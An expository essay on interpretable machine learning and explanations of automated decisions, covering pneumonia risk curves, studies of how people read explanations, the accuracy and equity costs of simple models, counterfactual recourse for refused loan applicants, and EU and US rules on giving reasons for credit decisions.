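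In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, with 46 features each, to predict who would die. They shifted each feature's curve so that it averaged zero over the training patients. A feature raises a patient's risk where its curve is above zero and lowers it where the curve is below. The age curve stays flat at about −0.27 until age 50, reaches zero at about 70 and rises to 0.35 at 86. If the baseline risk is 10% and the other features cancel out, a 40-year-old has a 7.8% risk of dying and an 86-year-old has a 13.6% risk.

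The curve also shows details that a coarser model would hide. Medical experts had earlier divided age into ten bands for logistic regression. The curve jumps at 67 and again at 86, but both jumps fall inside a band (64 to 68 and 84 to 88), so the banded model can't show them. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first might reflect retirement, which can change people's activity and health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or it might be an artefact of the model. The curve alone can't show whether these explanations are correct.

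A sum of single curves still can't represent a feature whose effect depends on another feature. Among patients without cancer, risk rises with age. Among those with cancer, it is highest for the youngest and falls with age. A single age curve would have to average the two patterns. The richer version of the model adds terms for pairs of features:

log-odds = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ).

A reader can view each pair as a heat map, with one feature on each axis and colour for the risk. The algorithm fits the single-feature curves first, ranks the pairs by how much of the remaining error they explain, and uses held-out data to decide how many to keep. For pneumonia it kept ten of 1,035 possible pairs, which made 56 terms in all. The AUROC was 0.843 for logistic regression, 0.846 for a random forest, 0.854 for the curves alone and 0.858 for the curves with pairs. The model with pairs was the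 most accurate of the models tested, but only slightly better than the curves alone.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The pneumonia records came from a mid-1990s project to work out which patients needed a hospital bed and which could safely stay at home. Neural networks made the best predictions, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one of the project's datasets, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team also tried a less accurate method that learned readable rules. One of these rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

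This pattern was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. Using a model with this pattern to keep them out of hospital would have taken away the care that was saving them.

The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients. However, they could not tell what other patterns like it the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression for the trial. That model had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but they could simply change the weight for asthma.

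A single short rule therefore exposed the danger about two decades before Caruana and colleagues published their curves. The case is good evidence for readable models, but not for preferring large ones to small ones. The additive model showed the asthma pattern again, but it also revealed a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, which the original project hadn't recognised as problems. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve also led them to discover that 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and nobody had one between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as zero.

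A model with only five features might have left out asthma, but that wouldn't necessarily have made it safe. The records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could identify many of the patients with asthma, so the model might still have rated them as low-risk.

The same problem affects repairs. A designer can delete the asthma curve from the additive model, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk, without changing the other curves. If the designer instead removes the asthma feature and retrains the model, the curves for correlated features can change and may include part of the asthma effect.

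A readable model can also have too many terms for anyone to study. Caruana and colleagues built a second model, with 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, and showed only the six terms that added most to each patient's risk. For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, all six were drugs, mostly for cancer and its side effects. Together they added 1.54 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 4.7. (The paper says that they triple the odds.) Raising the risk from the average of about 9% to 93% takes an increase of about 4.9 in the log-odds, and the six terms account for about a third of that. Even when a model is fully readable, a short list of its terms can give users a very incomplete explanation.

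### Can people take in the extra detail?

In the apartment-price experiments, the people with the most to read did worst, which the researchers attributed to information overload. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) expected the longest explanations to overload people but found the opposite.

The researchers built a music recommender that first chose artists by finding 15 listeners with similar tastes, then chose songs using 100 decision trees. Seventeen people without a background in computer science each listened to up to eight recommended songs, with explanations on paper, and said why they thought the system had chosen each one. The researchers varied soundness by explaining the choice of song with either the real trees or a simpler imitation. They varied completeness by changing how much else they described.

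| Soundness and completeness | How the sheet explained the song | What else people saw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | Sample of the real trees | All 15 listeners, the system's certainty, a chart of the whole process | Three of the four best scores |
| Both medium | One tree imitating the 100 | Ten listeners, the system's certainty | Mostly low scores |
| High soundness, low completeness | Sample of the real trees | Five listeners | Among the worst scores |
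| Low soundness, high completeness | One tree with a single question | Same as the first group | Second-best average, three lowest trust ratings |

The score was the number of correct statements about the system minus the number of incorrect ones, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the best was 8.4. Kulesza and colleagues conclude that completeness matters more than soundness, because both groups with very complete explanations scored higher on average than the other two.

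However, each group had only four people, except the medium one, which had five. If the explanations had made no difference, one of the groups would still have taken at least three of the top four places about 12% of the time. The scoring also favoured fuller explanations, because people who had seen a chart of the whole process had more correct things to say about it. The study shows that some people can cope with a long explanation over a session of up to two hours, but it is too small to show that most people can, or to rank completeness above soundness.

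The results on trust suggest how oversimplifying can backfire. One participant, whose sheets kept giving loudness as the reason, couldn't understand why the system never used energy or anything else. The system did use other features, but the one-question tree left them out. People in this group rightly distrusted their explanations but couldn't tell what was wrong with them. They rated the explanations as slightly more accurate than complete, when they were actually more complete than accurate. A designer therefore can't use such ratings to tell whether an explanation is inaccurate or merely incomplete.

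The detail did have drawbacks. People who saw the real trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more information about twice as often as the others. Kulesza and colleagues also worry that a complicated sheet draws attention away from everything else. People who saw the real trees looked at the chart of the whole process 0.8 times on average, while those with the one-question tree looked at it 1.4 times. But half of the people who saw the real trees never received the chart. If the average includes them, those who did receive it looked at it about 1.6 times, and the figures don't support the worry.

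Kulesza and colleagues mostly explained how the system worked. They told participants which people's listening histories had supplied the training songs but little else about the data, although data can matter as much as the model. The asthma rule was dangerous only because of how hospitals had treated the patients in the records, which neither the rule nor the curve showed. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested explanations that focus on the data. They gave 32 people either a summary or a detailed account of the training data behind a property recommendation tool, either all at once or in steps (progressive disclosure).

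People preferred the detailed accounts and rated them higher for trust, fairness and understanding, even though they took more mental effort. Showing the detail in steps made people feel that they had learned more, but it "did not effectively mitigate cognitive load". According to Anik's project page, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, however, people who received the detail in steps found it no more demanding than a summary and wrote the best critiques of the tool. The published paper is the better authority, so a designer shouldn't count on showing detail in steps to prevent overload. The ratings also don't show that people understood more, since Baer and colleagues found that people often believe they understand a system when they can barely predict it.

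### What readers can't see, and what they make up

When two features usually occur together, a short model may keep either one. Suppose 200 of the lender's last 1,000 borrowers had missed a payment, and 60% of them defaulted, compared with 10% of the rest. The number of recent credit applications made no difference to whether people repaid, but 190 of the 200 had made many applications, and so had ten of the other 800.

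A rule that refuses everyone with a missed payment would misjudge 16% of these borrowers, and one that refuses everyone with many applications would misjudge about 17%. With a margin of one percentage point, both belong to the Rashomon set, the collection of near-best models. They disagree on only 20 borrowers in 1,000. If a sample of 200 contained two borrowers with a missed payment but not many applications, and two with many applications but no missed payment, the less accurate rule would do at least as well as the other about a quarter of the time.

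Each rule would describe its own model perfectly, but someone who took the second as a fact about borrowers would conclude that applying for credit leads to default. An additive model with a curve for each of the two features would at least show the reader both candidates. Its curves could also be misleading, though, because the model would have to separate the two features using the same 20 people. Caruana and colleagues warn against interpreting even their detailed curves as causal.

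Readers also fill gaps in explanations themselves. Every participant in Kulesza and colleagues' study at some point assumed that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they had a complete list of its inputs. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) measured this tendency in 200 people, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Each person saw four kinds of explanation for models that predicted disease from seven features. For each explanation, they marked two statements "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation confirmed or refuted one statement and gave no basis for judging the other.

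| Explanation | What it showed | Correct about what it covered | Correctly answered "cannot infer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | How two features affect one patient's result | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | How much the model relies on each feature overall | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | A change in two features and its effect on one patient's result | 53% | 39% |
| The model itself | The formula or tree | 50% | about 27% |

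The approximate figures are estimates from the paper's regression results. For three of the four explanations, people did worse than random guessing, which would have been right a third of the time. They drew conclusions that the explanation didn't support. For example, many people assumed that two features were the most important because they were shown a picture of how those two affected a result. When shown which features mattered overall, they inferred whether raising a feature would raise the risk. For feature importance and for the model itself, people who made this mistake were significantly more confident than those who avoided it.

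These results don't show that shorter explanations cause more misreading. The decision surface and the counterfactual both dealt with just two features, yet people misread the counterfactual least. People found both of the two most misread explanations easy. Each kind of explanation also had its own statements, so some of the differences may come from the wording.

A lender that writes "You missed a payment" should expect some applicants to conclude that this was the biggest factor, or the only one. The lender could add a warning, but it can't list everything the letter omits. In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second explanation chosen to prevent the most likely mistake. For example, a patient who learns that cholesterol contributed most to a predicted heart attack risk may think that lowering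 cholesterol is the only way to change the result. A second explanation could show that modest changes in blood pressure and exercise would also work. On its own, the second explanation might suggest that cholesterol hardly matters. The proposal is sensible, but they haven't yet tested whether people given both explanations make fewer mistakes.

A short reason can also make a difficult case look easy. *Simplicity isn't as simple as you think*, a 2025 workshop paper, found that methods can produce simple explanations for cases that people find hard to label, and that these explanations may not match the reasons people would give. In lending, applicants with a 51% and a 95% risk of default could receive the same one-line reason. A loan officer who saw only that line wouldn't know which refusal needed closer review.

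### Accuracy and equity

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove in *Simplicity Creates Inequity* that simplifying a model can make it both less accurate and less equitable than it needs to be. A designer who accepts the losses that come with a small model, hoping it will be fairer because people can inspect it more easily, may therefore end up with a less fair one.

In their framework, a simple model sorts applicants into cells by fixing the values of some features and ignoring the others, as a small decision tree does. Everyone in a cell gets the cell's average score, and the lender accepts people from the best cell downwards. Efficiency is the average quality of the people it accepts, and equity is the share of them who belong to a disadvantaged group. The proof makes four main assumptions:

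- Two applicants with the same features are equally good, whichever group they belong to.
- Every combination of features occurs in both groups.
- The better a combination of features is, the larger the advantaged group's share of the people who have it.
- Different sets of applicants don't have exactly the same average quality by coincidence.

Suppose the lender has 2,000 applicants, half of them from each group.

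| Features | Chance of repaying | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment, low credit use | 95% | 500 | 200 |
| No missed payment, high credit use | 75% | 200 | 200 |
| Missed payment, low credit use | 60% | 150 | 200 |
| Missed payment, high credit use | 40% | 150 | 400 |

The lender can make 500 loans. To keep its model simple, it looks only at missed payments and chooses at random among the 1,100 people without one. The next table compares this rule with three others.

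| Rule for 500 loans | Repay | From the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments only | 87.7% | 36% |
| The same, but first accept disadvantaged applicants who also have low credit use | 89.7% | 53% |
| Missed payments and group, choosing whoever is likeliest to repay | 89.3% | 0% |
| Missed payments and credit use, ignoring group | 95.0% | 29% |

The second rule is better than the first on both measures because 200 excellent applicants from the disadvantaged group can't stand out under the simple model. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that, under their assumptions, every simple model has a more complex alternative that does at least as well on both measures however many people the lender accepts, and strictly better on both for some number of loans.

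The third rule illustrates their other main result. When the lender knows an applicant's credit use, also knowing their group doesn't help it predict repayment, but once it drops credit use, group membership does help. Among people without a missed payment, 89.3% of the advantaged group repay, compared with 85.0% of the disadvantaged group. Dropping credit use therefore gives a lender that cares only about repayment a reason to discriminate.

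The incentive can be strong enough to make group membership the best feature to keep. Suppose there are three signs of reliability, each present in 90% of one group and 10% of the other, and that people repay if they have at least two. If the lender can use only one feature to accept half of its applicants, choosing by group gives a repayment rate of 97.2%, while choosing by any one sign gives 91.0%.

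Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks grew after the laws took effect. One explanation is that employers relied more on race when they could no longer see the record.

The theorem doesn't mean a fuller model is automatically fairer. In the example, the most accurate rule that ignores group gives 29% of loans to disadvantaged applicants, a smaller share than the simple model does. The rule that improves both measures has to treat the groups differently, by counting low credit use in favor of only one of them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow this, partly because schools and employers often take disadvantage into account deliberately. Where the law forbids lenders to do so, they may be unable to use the better rule.

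The third assumption is also demanding, because it must hold for every combination of features. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that a lower average for the disadvantaged group isn't enough to satisfy it. In their counterexample, that group has an average quality of 0.174, against 0.182 for the advantaged group. Yet its average is higher both among people who have a certain feature (0.825 against 0.72) and among those who don't (0.050 against 0.047). This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which splitting the data reverses a comparison. A simple model that uses this feature and group membership ranks the disadvantaged group higher both among people with the feature and among those without it, and no other rule beats the model on both measures.

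Agarwal, in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, drops this assumption for simple models that ignore group membership and still finds that a more complex rule can improve both accuracy and equity. The result also holds for another fairness measure, which counts mistakes and weights those that hurt the disadvantaged group at least as heavily as those that hurt the advantaged one. But the improved rule again has to use group membership.

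Both papers leave out linear models, and a scoring system is one because it computes a weighted sum. The more general version of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result may still cover a scoring system that ignores group, provided that people with safer totals repay more often. The system then sorts applicants into a few cells in the right order, which seems to be all that version requires.

Finally, the proofs assume that the lender knows the true average for every cell. In practice, the lender has to estimate these averages from past loans, and dividing 200 loans into many small cells could add more error than it removes. Under the third assumption, strong applicants from the disadvantaged group are relatively rare, so the lender would have little data on the people the extra detail should help.

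## What does a person need in order to change a decision made about them?

A refused applicant has little use for every curve in a model, but a short reason can be just as useless if the applicant can't act on it. In an invented example, a lender refuses anyone who scores 4 or more, and Applicant A scores 5, with 3 points for a missed payment and 2 for high credit use. Removing either one would get A the loan. Both reasons are true and fit on one line, but only the second helps A, who can start paying down debt today but can't undo a missed payment.

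Applicant B also has a new job and scores 6. Removing the missed payment is the only single change that would bring B's score below 4, but B can't do that. B would have to both pay down the debt and stay in the job until it has lasted a year, which would bring the score to 3. A lender that always gave the fewest features needed to flip a decision, which is roughly what the Sparse Explanation Value counts, would tell B only about the missed payment and leave out the two changes B can make.

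Dates would help B too. The model counts only payments missed in the past year, so if B missed a payment eleven months ago, B could wait a month and reapply with a score of 3. B couldn't learn this from "missed payment" or "high credit use."

Whether a reason is actionable also depends on what the person wants to do. If the missed payment is a clerical error, A most needs to hear that reason, and the credit-use reason wouldn't help A dispute the error. A lender that left out everything applicants can't change would hide facts they might need to contest.

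### Counterfactual explanations and recourse

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, such as "If you had used under half of your available credit, we would have approved you." Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2018) proposed explaining automated decisions this way in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. Their method searches for a similar case x′ that gets the desired result, by minimising

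λ(f(x′) − y)² + d(x, x′),

where x is the applicant's actual features, f(x′) is the model's output for the altered ones, y is the desired output, and d is the distance between x and x′. The algorithm raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y. To make features comparable, Wachter and her co-authors divide each change by the feature's typical spread in the data and add up the results. This tends to concentrate the change in a few features, for much the same reason that the lasso sets some coefficients to zero.

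The lender can produce such an explanation without revealing its model, and the model doesn't have to be readable. But the formula alone doesn't stop the search from removing A's missed payment or making B ten years younger, which would produce a true statement about the model that neither A nor B could use.

Recourse is a feasible change by which a person can obtain a different decision. Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, treated finding it as a problem of its own:

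minimise cost(a, x) subject to f(a(x)) = 1 and a ∈ A(x).

Here a is an action, a(x) is the applicant's features after taking it, and f(a(x)) = 1 means that the model now approves. A(x) is the set of actions open to this applicant, which excludes lowering their age and lets time in a job go up but not down. In *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning*, Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues (2026) write that a counterfactual explanation aims to minimise a distance between two cases, whereas recourse aims to minimise the burden on a person.

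Sometimes no action meets both conditions. If the lender gave 4 points for a missed payment instead of 3, anyone who had missed one would have to wait until it was a year old, whatever else they did. Ustun, Spangher and Liu's method can prove that an applicant has no recourse under a linear classifier, such as a scoring system, so a designer can check before launch how many people the model would leave without recourse. With a three-feature system, the designer can check this by reading the table of all eight cases.

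### Fewest changes or least effort

The recourse problem does not define "cost", and different definitions can lead to different advice. Suppose the lender's 20-feature model refuses Applicant C, who has only three feasible ways to get the loan. The table measures each change in percentile points. Going from earning more than 30% of applicants to earning more than 65% of them is a change of 35 points.

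| Action for Applicant C | Features changed | Sum of shifts | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income by 35 points | 1 | 35 | 35 |
| Lower credit use by 12 points and the loan amount by 10 | 2 | 22 | 12 |
| Improve income, credit use, loan amount and number of recent applications by 8 points each | 4 | 32 | 8 |

A lender that wants the shortest letter would recommend the first action, which C might need years to complete. A lender that wants to minimise the total change would recommend the second. One that wants to minimise the largest single change would recommend the third, which requires only small changes but gives C four of them to keep track of.

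Chatzis and colleagues use the last of these measures, the maximum percentile shift:

cost(a, x) = maxⱼ |Qⱼ(new value of feature j) − Qⱼ(old value of feature j)|,

where Qⱼ(v) is the share of people whose value for feature j is at most v. They prefer it to an ordinary distance because it doesn't depend on whether someone records income in dollars or thousands of dollars. It also reflects how hard it is to move within a population. But because only the largest shift counts, changing a second or third feature is free as long as each moves no further than the first. Anyone who uses this measure and wants short advice has to limit the number of features separately.

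### What a limit on the number of changes costs

Chatzis and colleagues tested such a limit in a study of recourse summaries. A recourse summary divides the people a model has refused into groups and gives each group one action, so that an auditor can compare what different people would have to do. Their method, SOGAR, builds the groups with a small decision tree. It scores a summary on its average cost and its recourse loss, the share of refused people for whom the recommended action would not change the model's output.

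Either recourse loss or cost is easy to lower if the other is allowed to rise. On the Adult dataset, American census records labelled by whether a person earns over $50,000, the older method GLOBE-CE had a recourse loss of zero. But its average cost was 0.97, so following its advice would have meant moving from near one end of the population to near the other on some feature. On Attrition, a dataset of employees who stayed or left, another method, AReS, had a cost of just 0.02 with one classifier, but its advice failed for 97% of people. SOGAR therefore returns every summary whose cost can't be lowered without raising its loss, and a single run on Adult produces thousands of them.

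The lender's scoring system can show why a limit on changes increases the loss. Say it has refused 100 people, all of whom have missed a payment:

- 50 also have high credit use, like A.
- 20 also have a new job.
- 30 have both, like B.

If the lender may recommend only one change to everyone, its best advice is to lower credit use. This works for 50 people, so the loss is 50%. If the lender may split people into two groups and recommend one change to each, it can tell the 80 people with high credit use to lower it and the other 20 to stay in their jobs, which reduces the loss to 30%. More groups won't help, because the 30 people like B need two changes. If the lender may recommend two changes, it can tell everyone to make both, and the loss is zero.

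By default, SOGAR's actions can change up to three features. Chatzis and colleagues lowered this limit to two. In a separate test, they cut the tree's depth from three questions to two, which at least halves the maximum number of groups worth comparing. The classifier was LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, and the figures are averages over ten splits of the data.

| Recourse loss | Three features, three questions | Two features, three questions | Three features, two questions |
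|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Attrition (staff leaving) | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Bank (response to marketing) | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.08 |
| German (credit risk) | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

On the Adult dataset, advice that could change only two features failed for 44% of people, compared with 17% when it could change three. Chatzis and colleagues explain that the shorter actions can't include all the changes that harder cases need. Describing the groups more briefly did much less damage on three of the four datasets. A designer who has to shorten a recourse summary should therefore consider merging some groups before removing changes from the advice.

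The 44% figure partly depends on which summary Chatzis and colleagues chose. For their main results, they selected the one with the lowest sum of cost and loss, and they seem to have done the same here. With two features on Adult, cost and loss each varied a lot between splits (with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.18), but their sum varied little (0.04). Another choice could have lowered the loss but made the advice more demanding. The tighter limit still made the results worse overall, since the sum rose from 0.52 to 0.84.

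Some of the 44% of people left without a better outcome could probably have reached one with two changes chosen for them individually, but they had to share an action with everyone else in their group. German is the only lending dataset of the four, and its loss rose by just five percentage points. In all four datasets, an action "worked" if the classifier's output changed when a computer edited the features, and nobody asked people to carry out the advice.

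Recourse can also be unequal. Chatzis and colleagues audited a classifier trained on Adult that gave the unfavourable prediction to 86.5% of women and 55.1% of men. Their reported disparate impact ratio of 0.64 compares these two rates, but the usual four-fifths test compares the favourable rates, 13.5% and 44.9%, and would give 0.30. In 96.4% of 4,142 summaries, the sum of cost and loss was higher for women than for men, by 0.093 on average. About three-quarters of that gap came from advice that failed more often for women, and the rest from advice that required more of them. An applicant can't see this kind of difference from a single letter, even an accurate one.

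### When following the advice doesn't work

Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan (2020) argue in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that explanations which pick out a few features are useful only under certain easily overlooked assumptions. One is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Raise your income by $10,000" describes a result, and the person still has to work out whether to ask for more hours, retrain or move to another city.

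They also question whether the training data can show how hard different changes are. Chatzis and colleagues' measure assigns the same difficulty to a change of eight percentile points in income as to one of eight points in credit use. For a nurse on a fixed pay scale with some savings, paying off a card is much easier than earning more. For someone paid by the hour with no savings, earning more could be easier. The lender knows the distribution of both features but not whether C is more like the nurse or the hourly worker.

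A third assumption is that features matter only to the decision at hand. Advice that is correct about the model can still harm A, who might get the loan by using all of an emergency fund to pay off a credit card, then fall behind on rent after the boiler breaks.

Finally, Barocas and his co-authors point out that such advice assumes the model is stable over time, is monotonic and has only two outcomes. If the lender lowers its refusal threshold from 4 to 3 while A is paying down debt, A's new score of 3 is no longer good enough. If the model isn't monotonic, someone who does more than the letter recommended may be worse off than someone who does exactly that. Lenders also often set an interest rate as well as deciding yes or no, so an applicant who just gets under the threshold may receive an expensive loan.

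Trying to fix these problems creates others. To recommend the easiest change, the lender would need to know about A's savings, family and job prospects, so an explanation meant to respect A's independence would require prying into A's life. The lender also gains power by choosing which of several true reasons to disclose. It could recommend the change that profits it most, such as moving A's card debt into one of its own products.

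A small model avoids some of this. If the lender publishes its three lines of points, A can compare every route using facts that only A knows, and the lender doesn't have to guess them. The scoring system is also monotonic, so paying off more debt than necessary never adds points. But the model can still change, and a published scoring system is easier to game.

The causal objection goes further, because it applies even when the model stays the same and the applicant follows the advice exactly. Suppose A takes a better-paid job to pay off the debt. Credit use falls below half, which removes 2 points, but the new job adds 1. A now scores 4, and the lender refuses again. The counterfactual explanation was true, since lower credit use would have brought approval if nothing else had changed, but A's way of lowering it also changed A's job.

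Amir-Hossein Karimi, Bernhard Schölkopf and Isabel Valera (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore proposed searching over actions in a causal model. The condition f(a(x)) = 1 stays, but a(x) now includes the action's effects on other features. Some of these effects help the applicant. If higher pay usually leads C to use less credit, a smaller rise than the ordinary calculation suggests might be enough. But the lender needs to know how the features affect each other, and it usually can't learn that from past loan records alone.

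An action can also change the decision without changing the outcome the model predicts. In the logistic regression behind the lender's points, A's estimated risk of default is 66%, and lower credit use reduces the estimate to 43%. A could lower credit use by asking for a higher credit limit, the loophole Lipton described. If 100 people like A did so and their true risk stayed at 66%, the lender would approve them all expecting 43 defaults and would get about 66. Even if A paid off the debt instead, A's true risk may not fall to 43%. That estimate comes from people who were already using little credit, perhaps because they had steadier incomes or more cautious habits, which one large repayment wouldn't give A.

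An applicant who gets a loan and then defaults may be worse off than before. If enough people lower their credit use to get loans and then default, the lender will retrain its model, low credit use will count for less, and the same advice will stop working for later applicants. Recourse is most dependable when it is based on features that affect repayment, and a model's accuracy doesn't show which features do.

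### What the law requires

European and American rules both favour short explanations, but for different reasons. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile phone company refused a customer, named only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Yet the score and other information that Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested very good credit standing. The firm also told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally, a brief explanation that didn't account for the refusal.

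The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions made solely by automated means. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought CK should get the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also thought the firm should list the scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

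The CJEU took a different view of what makes an explanation meaningful. It held that a firm must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used, even if the model is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile like CK's, the judges suggested that it could be enough to explain how far different data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

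The judges rejected formulas because people can't follow them, but people might well be able to follow a three-line scoring system. Even a short explanation must be accurate. If Dun & Bradstreet's actual profile of CK differed from the one it had shown her, the company had to explain the difference. A firm that claims its method is a trade secret must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the person may see.

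According to the judgment, which doesn't mention improvement, this right is mainly meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision. A counterfactual about credit use might meet the intelligibility standard but leave A unaware of a missed payment recorded in error. A separate part of the same GDPR article gives A access to the underlying data, so A may need both the counterfactual and the data.

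The EU's AI Act adds another right in Article 86, which Chatzis and colleagues cite as one reason for making automated decisions open to inspection. It entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of a decision's main elements and of the role played in it by certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a loan officer makes the final decision. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, so that date may no longer hold.

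In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific principal reasons when they refuse credit. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. The regulation sets no number of reasons, but according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, applicants are unlikely to benefit from more than four. The commentary also requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender considered.

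The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the commentary's example, in which a notice may give "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". A lender could send A a notice that reads "payment history; proportion of credit used". A would know which records to check, but not that the cut-off for credit use is one half, or that getting below it would be enough.

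In May 2022 the CFPB applied these rules to machine learning in Circular 2022-03, which told lenders not to use complex algorithms that leave them unable to give specific and accurate reasons (ABA Banking Journal, *CFPB to lenders*, 2022). *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the checklist in the CFPB's sample forms when the listed reasons don't match the real ones. In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents, which according to the law firm Hudson Cook included guidance on these notices.

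Lenders must still give reasons after the withdrawal, because that duty comes from the regulation. The CFPB's *About Consumer Financial Protection Circulars* explains that circulars are policy statements and impose no legal requirements on lenders. The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programmes, not the notice of reasons.

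Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026, with much the same message as its 2022 circular. Liput runs a company that sells risk-management services to lenders. The CFPB's *Regulations and policy* lists rules from 22 April and 1 May 2026 but no such circular. The circular doesn't appear in the CFPB's *Recent updates* either, though that list is mostly press releases and reports, so it remains unconfirmed. Lenders have the same duty to give accurate reasons whether or not it exists.

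| Rule | Understanding | Contesting | Improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it | Requires the procedure and principles actually applied | The main purpose of the right | Not required, though a counterfactual may help |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Requires the system's role and the decision's main elements | May help, but the article creates no separate right to contest | Not required |
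| Regulation B | Requires specific principal reasons | Helps applicants spot wrong facts | Not required, and the notice need not give a direction or a target |

None of these rules requires a lender to find a feasible action for the applicant. A lender that wanted to could write to A: "You missed a payment in March. If that is wrong, send us proof and we will reconsider. You also use 70% of your available credit. Under our current rules, we would approve you if you used half or less and stayed in your present job." This letter is only a few lines longer than a list of principal reasons. It gives A a fact to dispute, a target for credit use and a warning about changing jobs, the change most likely to undo A's effort.

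## Can a complex model give short and true reasons?

A lender with a 20-feature model could send A almost the same letter if only a few features decided A's case. A has no use for the other features, so the lender may have no reason to give up accuracy for a smaller model. This is the main objection to small classifiers. Sun and colleagues argue that people care only about the decisions that affect them, so designers should aim for short explanations, which don't always require short models. This argument works only if the explanations are also true.

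### Counting the features behind one decision

The Sparse Explanation Value (SEV) is the smallest number of features that must be copied from a person to a reference case, or the other way round, to flip the decision. The reference case is a typical member of the group that gets the better outcome, with the group's average for each numerical feature and its most common value for each categorical one. For the lender's scoring system, suppose the reference is an applicant with no missed payments, low credit use and a long-held job, who scores 0. To explain a refusal, a computer searches for the fewest features that flip the decision when copied between this applicant and the refused one.

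The copying can go in either direction. Let x be the refused applicant, r the reference and S a set of features, with f equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 for an approval. Then

SEV-minus = smallest |S| such that f(x with S copied from r) = 0,

SEV-plus = smallest |S| such that f(r with S copied from x) = 1,

where |S| is the number of features in S. Restricted SEV is SEV-minus with a list of features that S may not contain, such as age or anything else the applicant can't change.

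Applicant B has a missed payment (3 points), high credit use (2) and a new job (1). The lender refuses anyone with 4 or more points.

| Measure for B | Starting score | Smallest set of features to copy | New score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEV-plus | 0 (reference) | Missed payment and new job | 4, refuse | 2 |
| SEV-minus | 6 (B) | Missed payment | 3, approve | 1 |
| Restricted SEV, missed payment fixed | 6 (B) | Credit use and job | 3, approve | 2 |

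A missed payment alone wouldn't get a typical applicant refused, so SEV-plus is 2. (High credit use would serve as well as the new job.)

The computer tests each change on the model itself, so the reason is sound however many features the model has. It tries each feature alone, then every pair, then every group of three. For a 20-feature model, that takes 20, 190 and 1,140 tests. The search is quick when a short reason exists. But on the FICO dataset of home-equity borrowers, where reasons from a boosted-tree model were longer, over a third of cases took more than a second and one took 69 seconds.

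Sun and colleagues measured SEV on models that nobody had trained for short explanations. These are the averages for a small neural network:

| Dataset (number of features) | SEV-plus | SEV-minus |
|---|---|---|
| German credit (20) | 1.04 | 1.58 |
| COMPAS, reoffending (7) | 1.01 | 1.53 |
| Adult, income (14) | 2.97 | 1.21 |
| FICO, credit risk (23) | 1.01 | 2.83 |
| MIMIC-III, death in intensive care (14) | 4.27 | 1.21 |

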